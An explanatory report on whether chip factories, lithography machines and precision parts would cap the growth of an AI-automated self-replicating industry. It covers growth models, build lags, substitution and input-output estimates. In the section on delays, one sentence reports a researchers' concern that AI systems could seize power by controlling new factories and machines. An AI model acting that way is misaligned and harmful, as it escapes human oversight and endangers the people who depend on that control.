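# Chip factories, lithography machines and precision parts as limits on the growth of a self-replicating industry

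## What is a self-replicating industrial base, and why would one slow sector matter?

A self-replicating industrial base is a set of factories, mines, power plants and robots that can together produce more of themselves with little or no human labour. Nobody has built one. Much of the early engineering work on the idea concerned space. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA conference paper, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has since shifted the discussion to industry on Earth. If AI systems planned and supervised factory work and robots did the handling, ordinary industry as a whole could become such a base.

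Industry already makes its own machines. Steelworks supply the makers of machine tools, and machine tools shape parts for the next steelworks. Workers are the one input that factories don't make, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats this as the critical limit on physical production. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Once robots can do the work, factories can make their own workforce too. Output can then go back into building more capacity, so industry grows in proportion to its own size, that is, exponentially.

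Whether this would happen is disputed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, weighs nine objections and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth looks plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted and physical bottlenecks in production remain an open question. Chip factories and the machines that equip them are an obvious place to look for such a bottleneck.

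### Doubling time and closure

An industry's doubling time is the time it takes to double its stock of productive machinery. If the stock grows at a steady, continuously compounded rate of g a year, it doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.693 / g. A growth rate of 0.07 a year gives a doubling time of about ten years, and a rate of 0.35 gives about two years.

Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-replicating system can make itself; it has to import the rest. *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines a factory with 100% closure as one that makes all its own components and all the tools needed to make them. Practical designs fall short of this. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes Alex Ellery's work at Carleton University in Canada on a machine that would eventually make most of its own parts but would at first receive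 electronic circuitry, actuators and sensors from Earth. Researchers in this field call such imports "vitamins".

Suppose an industry has 1,000 machines, each with 100 parts, and can copy itself once a year. It makes 98 of the 100 parts, so its closure is 98%, and buys the other two, its "vitamins", from an outside supplier. The supplier ships 2,000 parts in the first year, exactly enough to copy every machine, and 10% more each year after that. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines grows as follows.

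| End of year | Machines, if the supplier keeps pace | Machines, if shipments grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4,310 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 7,105 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 16,937 |

In the tenth year the constrained industry grows by 16%, and its growth rate keeps falling towards the supplier's 10%. This result doesn't depend on the price of the two parts, which could cost a cent each. It would change if the industry could make the parts in-house, use a machine that needs only one of them, or find a supplier that can expand faster. Most of the disagreement about chips is about how soon any of these options would become available.

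### How fast might the machines double?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is one of the fuller recent treatments of automated industrial growth, though they present it as a rough research note. They expect this growth to happen in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Phones or other sensors let an AI system watch each job and advise the worker in real time, while other systems reorganise whole plants. The estimated gain, roughly a tenfold rise in physical output, multiplies three factors: about 2 for bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, about 3 for running firms as the best firms run, and about 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Multiplying these factors is generous, since the best workers may already cluster in the best firms, and those firms do better partly because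 of better equipment, which advice alone cannot supply.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, and industry becomes self-replicating. The factories replicate as a group, with some machines making parts for machines that make parts for others, rather than each robot copying itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, or very small machinery. Small things are quicker to build than large ones (bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals), so designers would have reason to keep shrinking the machines.

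Forethought estimates a robot doubling time of about a year at the start of the second stage, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it. The first of its two methods is based on how quickly factories produce their own value. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, which must be a slip), so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Construction time and the need to replace human labour, which accounts for about half of current costs, lengthen the estimate. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI shorten it by more, to a year or less.

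The second method, which carries less weight in the note, is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. It might cost $100,000, in which case it would pay for itself in five months. But growth at that speed would require new factories within weeks, and including their cost raises the estimate to one to two years. Savings on human planning and engineering then lower it to about one year.

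These are order-of-magnitude figures. Forethought's main text gives a year, while its appendix ends on "a few years". Binder estimates roughly a year from US government data on what each industry buys from every other, but his estimate is not independent, since the Forethought note credits him with helping to suggest its first method. Most robot production is now growing far more slowly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts the doubling time of annual robot-arm production at about eight years. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025, and the report describes that pace as probably anomalous.

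Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be quicker because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. If a robot becomes twice as easy to build, the same stock of robots can build new ones twice as fast. The size of this effect depends on how many times production must double before cost halves. Published estimates run from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and from 2 to 10 for energy, with about 3 for the economy as a whole. The only figure they found for robots is 1, from an investment firm that does not publish its raw data. They settle on a range of 1 to 5.

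With the whole-economy figure of 3 and a first doubling time of one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit within six years of the start, so something has to stop the acceleration. The note proposes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, based on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. The step from learning curves to this forecast is the weakest in the account, because it extends rates measured over modest expansions to an enormous one.

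Both methods for the initial figure also use averages. Dividing all manufacturing value by all manufacturing capital counts a dollar of tinned food the same as a dollar of machine tools, and a sector that expands unusually slowly can't be seen in the total. In a caveat to its forecast of later speeds, Forethought acknowledges that a type of physical capital could hold back growth if it improves more slowly than the rest and nothing can replace it.

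### Chips, and the factories that make them

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Manufacturers make many chips at a time on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cut them apart. They do this in a factory called a fab, short for fabrication plant. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States, the air is so clean that a cubic foot may hold no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger, and hundreds or thousands of specialised machines put each wafer through thousands of steps. Those machines account for most of the cost of the fab. A wafer can take months to go through the fab, a period called the wafer cycle time.

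Lithography prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and later steps use the pattern to remove or add material in the right places. The fab repeats this layer after layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. Older chips, and the less critical layers of new ones, need only deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 193 or 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies every EUV machine, and it has had multi-year order backlogs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $300 million, by the Samsung engineer's figures.

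The industry labels each generation of manufacturing, or process node, with a nominal size such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer node, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Moving to a new node or starting up a new fab raises the problem of yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 chips and the yield is 70%, the fab has 42 to sell. Yield is hard to improve by calculation alone because the manufacturing steps interact. The Samsung engineer explains that a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and engineers often find out only by running real wafers.

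Two kinds of chip matter for a self-replicating industry. AI accelerators are large, expensive chips that perform many calculations in parallel. They sit mostly in data centres, run the AI models that would replace human thought, and depend on advanced nodes, and therefore on EUV. Controller chips are small and mostly cheap, and fabs can generally make them at older nodes with DUV. PwC's *How industrial automation is driving chip demand* (2025) explains that programmable logic controllers in today's factories use chips to operate equipment remotely, and that microcontrollers do similar work on a smaller scale. *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* (Xiao, 2026) counts between 1,000 and 2,000 chips in a typical humanoid, about ten times as many as in a conventional industrial robot.

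An automated industry with too few accelerators would have fewer or less capable AI workers, and could ration them among the most valuable jobs. A shortage of controllers would instead leave some machine tools idle, because a machine tool cannot run without its controller.

### The bottleneck claim and the two camps

A self-replicating industrial base is an industry whose machines build more machines. If it can't do without some input, and the supply of that input can't be expanded any faster, then the industry can't keep doubling faster than that supply does. This is a simplified statement of the bottleneck claim. Stockpiles and idle capacity can support faster growth for a while.

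One camp holds that chip production will limit how fast the industry can grow. The Samsung engineer supposes that AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that output of advanced chips would then grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14% in industry projections. Capable humanoid robots would not change the estimate much. At these rates, output would double in a little over four years at best, compared with a little over five without the AI, and both are much longer than one year. The engineer calls the figure "ultimately a guess" and bases it on the time needed to build lithography machines, cure concrete and test wafers. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gives this view some support. IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* reports that he raised the question on stage of whether ASML would be the bottleneck,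 and answered that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody has built capacity at this scale and speed before. He also said that AI alone is now pushing the industry's growth beyond 20% a year, up from about 7%. That may be growth in sales rather than wafers, but it makes the engineer's baseline look low.

Economists make a more general version of the argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper on US growth, uses the term "weak links" for what would hold back explosive growth even as automation spreads.

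Others argue that chips are too small a part of industry to limit its growth. Binder finds that the robots and chips needed to automate production make up only a small fraction of total output. His more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts data centres at 0.5% of output and all electronics at 6.4% in an economy growing as fast as it can. An economy that needed many more chips could easily divert steel, machinery and robot labour into making them.

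The engineer and Binder disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The engineer asks what today's chip industry could do in two or three years, while Binder asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow once every sector had reached the right size. Both could be right if growth starts slowly and speeds up later. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) come close to this view in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The last of these has the longest delays, because new factories take years to build. Yet they put the chance that robots building chip factories could eventually sustain accelerating progress, even without further improvements in software or chip design, at about 80%.

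### What a delay would change

The length of the wait matters mainly because growth this fast turns a head start into a large lead in production. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times the production of its rival. At the 14% a year projected for advanced chips, it would have only 1.3 times as much. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the summary of a podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill, suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The summary does not explain the figure, though an economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double. Davidson and Hadshar add that the AI systems themselves could be a danger, since many of the ways they could seize power involve controlling new factories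 and machines.

If industry has to wait years for chips, other governments can see the build-up coming. Fabs and orders for lithography machines are large and visible, and the Samsung engineer considers them signs that would appear years before their effects, leaving time for safety research and for institutions to adapt. The wait would also give influence to the countries that control parts of the supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A wait of a few months would offer few of these benefits, because most legislatures need longer than that to pass a law.

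Slow chip production would delay a rapid build-up of factories and weapons more than a rapid rise in AI capabilities. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in improving AI software is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, and the engineer accepts that AI might improve itself in under a year through better algorithms on existing chips.

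## When does the slowest input set the pace of the whole?

The industry that bought in two of its 100 parts slowed towards its supplier's growth rate because its recipe never changed. A machine with 98 parts was worthless, however many spare copies of those 98 the industry could make. Economists call a recipe of this kind fixed proportions, or Leontief production, after the economist Wassily Leontief. If one unit of output takes c₁ of the first input, c₂ of the second and so on, and the available amounts are X₁, X₂ and so on, then output is

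Y = min(X₁/c₁, X₂/c₂, …, Xₙ/cₙ).

Suppose that input j grows at a rate of s a year and nothing can raise that rate. Output can never exceed Xⱼ/cⱼ, and this ceiling also rises at s a year. If output grows faster than s, it eventually reaches the ceiling and can then grow no faster than the ceiling does. This is the strict form of the bottleneck claim, and it follows arithmetically from its assumptions. Those who reject it for chips argue either that the proportions aren't really fixed or that something can raise s.

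### Balanced growth

In a self-replicating industry every input is some sector's output, so how fast a sector grows depends partly on what the others send it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* handles this with a method that goes back to John von Neumann's growth model, which appeared in English in 1945, and to Leontief's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. Let x be the list of all sectors' outputs. The matrix A gives the goods each sector uses up per unit of output, D gives the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment it must have. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, then

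x = Ax + Dx + B·dx/dt.

Everything the economy makes goes into current production, repairs or new equipment. The economy sustains its fastest growth when every sector expands at the same rate g, so that dx/dt = gx. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices without negative entries, guarantees that only one such rate is compatible with a positive amount of every good. This is the maximum balanced growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate. An economy that starts with the wrong mix of sectors has to change the mix first, and Binder's second instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that sectors grow at very different rates during that phase.

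Once growth is balanced, all sectors grow at the same rate, so "slowest sector" needs some care. Suppose every machine consists of a frame and a set of chips, and one machine takes a year to make a frame and a twentieth of a year to make a set of chips. A new machine then takes 1.05 machine-years of work, so the stock grows at 1/1.05 = 0.95 a year and doubles in about 8.7 months. If chips took ten times as much work, a new machine would take 1.5 machine-years and the doubling time would lengthen to 12.5 months. A third of all machines would then be making chips, instead of one in 21. The extra work on chips slows growth but doesn't cap it, because the industry moves machines into the chip sector until chips keep up.

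Chips cap the industry's growth rate only if their output has a limit that extra machines can't raise. If chip output could grow by at most 30% a year no matter what resources the chip plants received, the industry in this example would eventually double every 2.6 years, even though a set of chips takes only a twentieth of a machine-year to make.

### Build time and doubling time

Long build times don't necessarily limit growth in this way, although the Samsung engineer's forecast rests partly on them. A short equation shows that an industry whose plants take two years to build could still double in less than two years.

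Let K(t) be the stock of working plant. Each unit of plant produces enough in a year to build a further units, which start work after a construction lag of T years. Ignore wear, and suppose that all output goes into new plant. Then

dK/dt = a·K(t − T),

because the plant that starts work today is what the stock of T years ago produced. To find the steady growth rate, put K = K₀·e^(gt) into both sides. The left side becomes g·K₀·e^(gt) and the right side a·K₀·e^(gt)·e^(−gT). Cancelling what they have in common leaves

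g = a·e^(−gT).

With no lag, g equals a. With a lag of two years and a = 1, g is about 0.43 and the stock doubles in about 1.6 years. With the same lag and a = 10, g is about 1.1 and the stock doubles in about seven and a half months. The table gives the doubling time for other cases.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | No lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years | 4.0 years |
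| 1 | 8.3 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 25 days | 4.8 months | 7.5 months | 1.0 year |

In the bottom right-hand corner, plants take four years to build, yet the industry doubles every year because it builds many plants in parallel. A population can likewise double in less time than a child takes to grow up, if families are large enough. At a = 10 and T = 2, the working stock multiplies about ninefold while one plant is being built, so at any moment about eight plants are under construction for every one in operation.

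Even so, a two-year lag greatly reduces the gain from raising a. Going from 1 to 10 multiplies the growth rate by only about 2.6, instead of the ten it would be without the lag. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that at a 5% cost of capital, a two-year lag adds about 10% to a plant's effective cost, whereas in an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time. But he argues that the relevant lag is only about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually and the last ones go in just before the plant opens. This reduction doesn't apply to the months of testing and adjustment after the last machine arrives, when the whole investment is in place and earning nothing.

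Steady growth also takes time to set in. Suppose an industry has one working plant, nothing under construction, a = 10 and T = 2. No new plant opens for the first two years, however fast the later growth. Ten a year open over the next two, which brings the total to 21. The total reaches 241 after six years, because the newer plants have also been building. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) analysed a model in which output is proportional to capital and new capital arrives after a delay. He proved that the model economy has a single balanced growth path and approaches it in oscillations. A rapid build-up would probably be uneven in the same way, with surges of new plants and lulls between them.

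A value like 10 for a is unrealistic for industry as a whole. By Forethought's figures, US manufacturing adds value worth about half its physical capital each year, so a is about 0.5. With a two-year lag, the doubling time is then about 2.5 years, compared with 1.4 years without the lag.

A single sector can grow much faster than the average if its expansion uses little of its own product. Suppose, for illustration, that one year's chips from a fab would supply the controllers and computers for a hundred new fabs. Counting only chips, a is then 100, and with a two-year lag chip output could double in a little over four months. The rest of industry would have to supply the steel, machinery and construction work, which it can spare as long as the chip sector is small by comparison.

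The trouble starts when the things a plant is built from are themselves slow to multiply. A fab needs lithography machines, which need precision mirrors, which need polishing and measuring equipment. If each supplier waits until the layer below has expanded before it expands itself, the delays add up. With one year for the mirror plant, one for the lithography plant and two for the fab, the first additional chips arrive after four years. If all the layers expand together in anticipation of the same growth, the delays average out instead. For two sectors that each make the other's equipment, the growth rate satisfies

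g² = a₁a₂·e^(−g(T₁ + T₂)),

which is the growth rate of a single sector whose lag is the average of the two. A lot therefore depends on whether suppliers are willing to build ahead of firm orders.

Coordination can't sustain exponential growth if one layer doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Suppose the mirror maker can make only a fixed number of mirrors a year. The number of lithography machines then rises by the same amount every year, from 100 to 200 to 300. That is growth of 100% in the second year, 50% in the third and about 11% in the tenth. Changing a or T in the fabs doesn't prevent this slowdown.

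### How long slack can postpone the limit

Even a sector with a true ceiling on its growth need not hold anything back at first. Chip makers already supply phones, cars and data centres, and a young robot industry would need only part of what they make. Suppose that the industry doubles every year, that chip output grows by 30% a year (about twice the 14% in the industry projections that the Samsung engineer started from), and that chip supply is at first four times what the industry needs. Chips become scarce when

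4 × 1.3^t = 2^t, so t = ln 4 / ln(2/1.3) ≈ 3.2 years.

By then the industry is about nine times its original size. After that it can grow by only 30% a year.

The time a surplus lasts grows only with the logarithm of its initial size. Each doubling of the initial surplus adds about 1.6 years, so a tenfold surplus lasts 5.3 years and a hundredfold surplus 10.7. The growth rates matter more. If chip output grew by 60% a year, the original fourfold surplus would last 6.2 years. If chip output still grew by 30% a year but the industry doubled every two years instead of every year, the same surplus would last about 16 years.

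Stockpiles run down quickly under this kind of growth. A stockpile equal to ten years of current use would last three years if use doubled annually and nothing refilled it. Imports can last longer, since one country's industry may be small compared with the world market. A country that uses 2% of the world's chips and could outbid everyone else for the rest would have a fiftyfold surplus, enough for about nine years at the rates above. But it would be taking chips from every other buyer, and exporting governments might intervene well before the surplus ran out.

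### What substitution does to the ceiling

Real recipes usually bend. When chips are dear, a designer can put one controller in charge of two machines or go back to a mechanical timer. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. A value of 0 means fixed proportions, and a value of 1 means that each input keeps a constant share of total cost however scarce it becomes. Economists often use a formula in which the elasticity, σ, is the same at every scale. For chips C with a 5% share of cost and all other inputs M, measured so that everything starts at 1, it is

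Y = [0.05·C^r + 0.95·M^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose chips stay at 1 while everything else grows from 1 to 10. At σ = 0.25, r is −3 and output is (0.05 + 0.95/1,000)^(−1/3), or about 2.7. At σ = 0, the formula becomes the minimum rule and output stays at 1. At σ = 1, it becomes C^0.05 × M^0.95 and output is about 8.9.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if all else grows 10× | Output if all else grows 100× | Most output can reach with chips fixed | Chips' share of cost at 10× |
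|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 34% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | no limit | 5% |

At any elasticity of substitution below 1, the slowest input puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling's height depends heavily on the elasticity. After everything else has grown tenfold, output has almost reached the ceiling if the elasticity is 0.25, but could still nearly triple if it is 0.5.

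The last column weakens the argument that chips are too small a part of the economy to matter. Chips could have a 5% share today and a 98% share later, so we can't infer much from the present share unless we also know the elasticity. The same column also gives a reason to suspect that the formula exaggerates the problem. At σ = 0.25, the price of a chip relative to the price of output rises about fiftyfold. Engineers would then look for ways to do without chips that nobody has bothered with at today's prices. A constant elasticity, which economists normally estimate from much smaller changes, doesn't account for such substitutes. Substitution also gets easier with time, because a factory can't replace the controllers in its existing machines this month, but the next generation of machines can use different ones.

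### The dispute over weak links

Economists have carried on the same argument about the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a large set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Every task is then essential, and total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest one. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks. If those tasks make up a share q of the economy, output rises by a factor of

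(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% at the two economists' elasticity, and by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Infinite productivity at all the work people could do from a computer, roughly a third of the economy, would add about 18%. If 95% of tasks became infinitely productive and the other 5% never did, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which the economists put at 0.5% a year. This is the same calculation as the one for chips, with human labour as the 5% that doesn't grow.

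They also simulate the path to that point, in a model where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across US private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without acceleration. The other version assumes the whole economy matches the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

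The historical figures behind these simulations are fragile. To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and say when each was automated, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow version is also close to explosive growth, which occurs in their model when a measure of how strongly ideas, capital and automation reinforce one another exceeds 1. That measure is 0.95 for private business and about 2 for computers.

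Both camps accept that weak links stop mattering once machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when the last essential human task is automated. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), whose model theirs extends, also found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review this literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and call it a robust result that fully automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically affect growth. The camps disagree mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that growth can't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone, which puts off the large gains.

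In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that economists' forecasts are so much lower than those of AI researchers in large part because economists pay attention to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post compares this with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but the March 2026 draft of their paper has just under 10% for that year, so the post probably uses another version.

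*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that the slowest input sets the pace. It models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, while higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes when these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

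They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Whether it does is close to the point in dispute. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because the remaining tasks are automated slowly. The model behind the six-year figure also starts with software research already fully automated, which Jones and Tonetti don't assume even in their fast case.

Jones and Tonetti's slowest input is human skill, which improves by about 0.5% a year. In a fully automated industry short of chips, the slowest input would be something machines make, and its output might grow by 20 or 30% a year. The same reasoning about the ceiling applies, but the ceiling would rise far faster.

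*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses recipes with fixed proportions, so every input is a stricter weak link than any in Jones and Tonetti's model. Its economy still doubles in about a year, because machines can make more of every input, including labour. A weak link slows an economy down when it can't multiply along with the other inputs, and Binder's first calculation assumes there are no such inputs.

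Economists can measure how rigid the links are. Benjamin Jones (2025), in a paper on how far AI can speed up research, lists three quantities to estimate for each field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. This report has no comparable estimate for chips. The 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model describes substitution between tasks across whole industries, and the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 that they quote from Young (2025) is for capital and labour. Applying either number to controllers or lithography machines would be a guess.

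### When the claim holds

An essential input limits an industry's growth over a given period only if all of the following are true during that period:

- The industry has no substitute and can't quickly reduce the amount it needs. If designers cut the chips in each machine by 10% a year, chip output growing at 30% a year can support an industry growing at 44%, and the fourfold surplus in the example above lasts 4.3 years instead of 3.2.
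- It can't draw on stocks or imports, or on supplies that now go to other users. A stock has to be measured against future use, which is doubling.
- The sector that makes the input has no spare capacity. Plants that run one shift a day can add output without any construction at all.
- The sector's own output grows slowly even when it gets all the materials, machines and labour it can use. A long build time doesn't show this. Evidence would be a layer of suppliers that expands by fixed amounts, or one that can't expand in parallel with the others.

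Slack is greatest at the beginning, while substitutes and new suppliers take years to arrive, so the slowest input limits growth mainly in between. In the example with yearly doubling, chips become scarce after 3.2 years. If a substitute arrived at the end of year six, the industry would have roughly doubled since the shortage began, instead of growing almost sevenfold, and would be about 1.7 years behind where it would have been with unlimited chips.

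## Which sector do whole-economy calculations find slowest?

Finding the slowest input in a real economy requires data on what every industry buys and what equipment it uses. The US government publishes both, and Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used them for *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Among the industries that matter for growth, he finds that electricity supply would take longest to double. Chips don't limit growth in his results, though he concedes that a chip bottleneck might not show up in his data.

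### From government tables to a growth rate

The 2017 tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis list the dollar value of each good that each industry bought. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives its recipe, such as the cents' worth of steel and electricity in a dollar's worth of cars. Binder keeps the 398 goods that have a matching industry, and their recipes fill the matrix A in the growth equation of the previous section. Other tables give the value of each industry's buildings and equipment, which goes into B, and how fast they wear out, which goes into D. Binder also adds public roads, waterworks and power utilities, which private accounts leave out, and this raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

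Binder then replaces the workers with two new sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill. Industries with manual workers also hold robots, which cost $30,000 each in the central case. Each robot does the work of about four people because it runs around the clock. Nobody mass-produces such robots yet, so he gives the robot industry a blended recipe of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

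If every sector grows at the same rate g, the growth equation can be rearranged as

(I − A − D)⁻¹B·x = (1/g)·x,

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the amount every sector would have to produce, suppliers included, to rebuild all the equipment behind the output x. It equals x multiplied by 1/g, so the economy needs 1/g years of its own production to reproduce its equipment. In mathematical terms, x is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left and 1/g is its eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly even for 400 sectors.

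Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. Making a dollar of machines uses up 40 cents of machines and 5 cents of electricity, and requires a dollar's worth of machines in the factory. Making a dollar of electricity uses up 10 cents of machines and requires $7.60 worth of them in place, which is Binder's figure for the capital intensity of today's grid. For every dollar of machines, the economy also makes 5 cents of electricity. That leaves 1 − 0.4 − 0.005 = 0.595 dollars for expansion, and the equipment that has to expand is worth 1 + 0.05 × 7.6 = 1.38 dollars. The growth rate g is therefore 0.595/1.38, or 0.43 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.6 years. If power plants needed no equipment, it would double every 1.2 years. Electricity slows growth this much because it ties up 28% of the equipment in this example, even though it is less than 5% of output.

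Binder's results for the full economy depend on how hard plants run and on what it costs to replace workers. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How plants run | Labour is free | Central robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
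| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

In Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in August 2026, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by 40 to 45% in every row of the table, although he wrote that it would not affect the rate significantly. The economy would still double in about two years or less, so his broader claim about explosive growth holds. Since publication, Binder has changed the part of the model that covers the cost of replacing workers. On 9 May 2026 he recalibrated the robot and computing sectors to make them more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

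In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. The results don't seem specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, where he distrusts the data, growth rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Asked about China, he said he had found no reliable data but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

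### How waiting enters the calculation

The first instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns one construction lag to structures and another to all other capital. If materials wait T years for a plant to open, the model multiplies their cost by about e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, to account for the growth forgone. With capital running day and night, an average wait of six months for structures and five weeks for equipment lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. Waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46, which still means doubling every year and a half. Binder's rule is that the average wait is half the construction time, so a two-year wait corresponds to plants that take four years to build.

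In the third instalment, Binder gives each sector its own lags. He sets the wafer cycle time for chips at advanced nodes at 90 days, based on references from TSMC and Intel. Fabs are also among 19 industries, mostly heavy ones such as metals, refining and cement, that get an extra lag for commissioning after construction ends. In the main scenario, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay, makes production cycles three times faster, which cuts the 90 days to 30, and shortens commissioning about as much. He accepts that some processes have a physical minimum, including the curing of concrete and the gradual rise of yield in a new fab.

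This more detailed treatment gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the figure from two lags. The detail matters little because the model treats a wait as an increase in the inputs each chip needs. At that growth rate, a 90-day wait is equivalent to an increase of about 18%, and a 30-day wait to about 6%. No lag in the model makes chips unavailable, because the industry can always put more of its output into making them. Readers have questioned whether a real industry could do that.

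### Why electricity takes about four years

The rates so far describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the economy could change from today's mix. In the calculation, a planner decides at each moment how much every sector should produce and where to build new capacity. No sector can produce more than its existing plants allow, and nobody's consumption can fall below today's level. Binder uses 71 sectors because the 398-sector version takes too long to solve.

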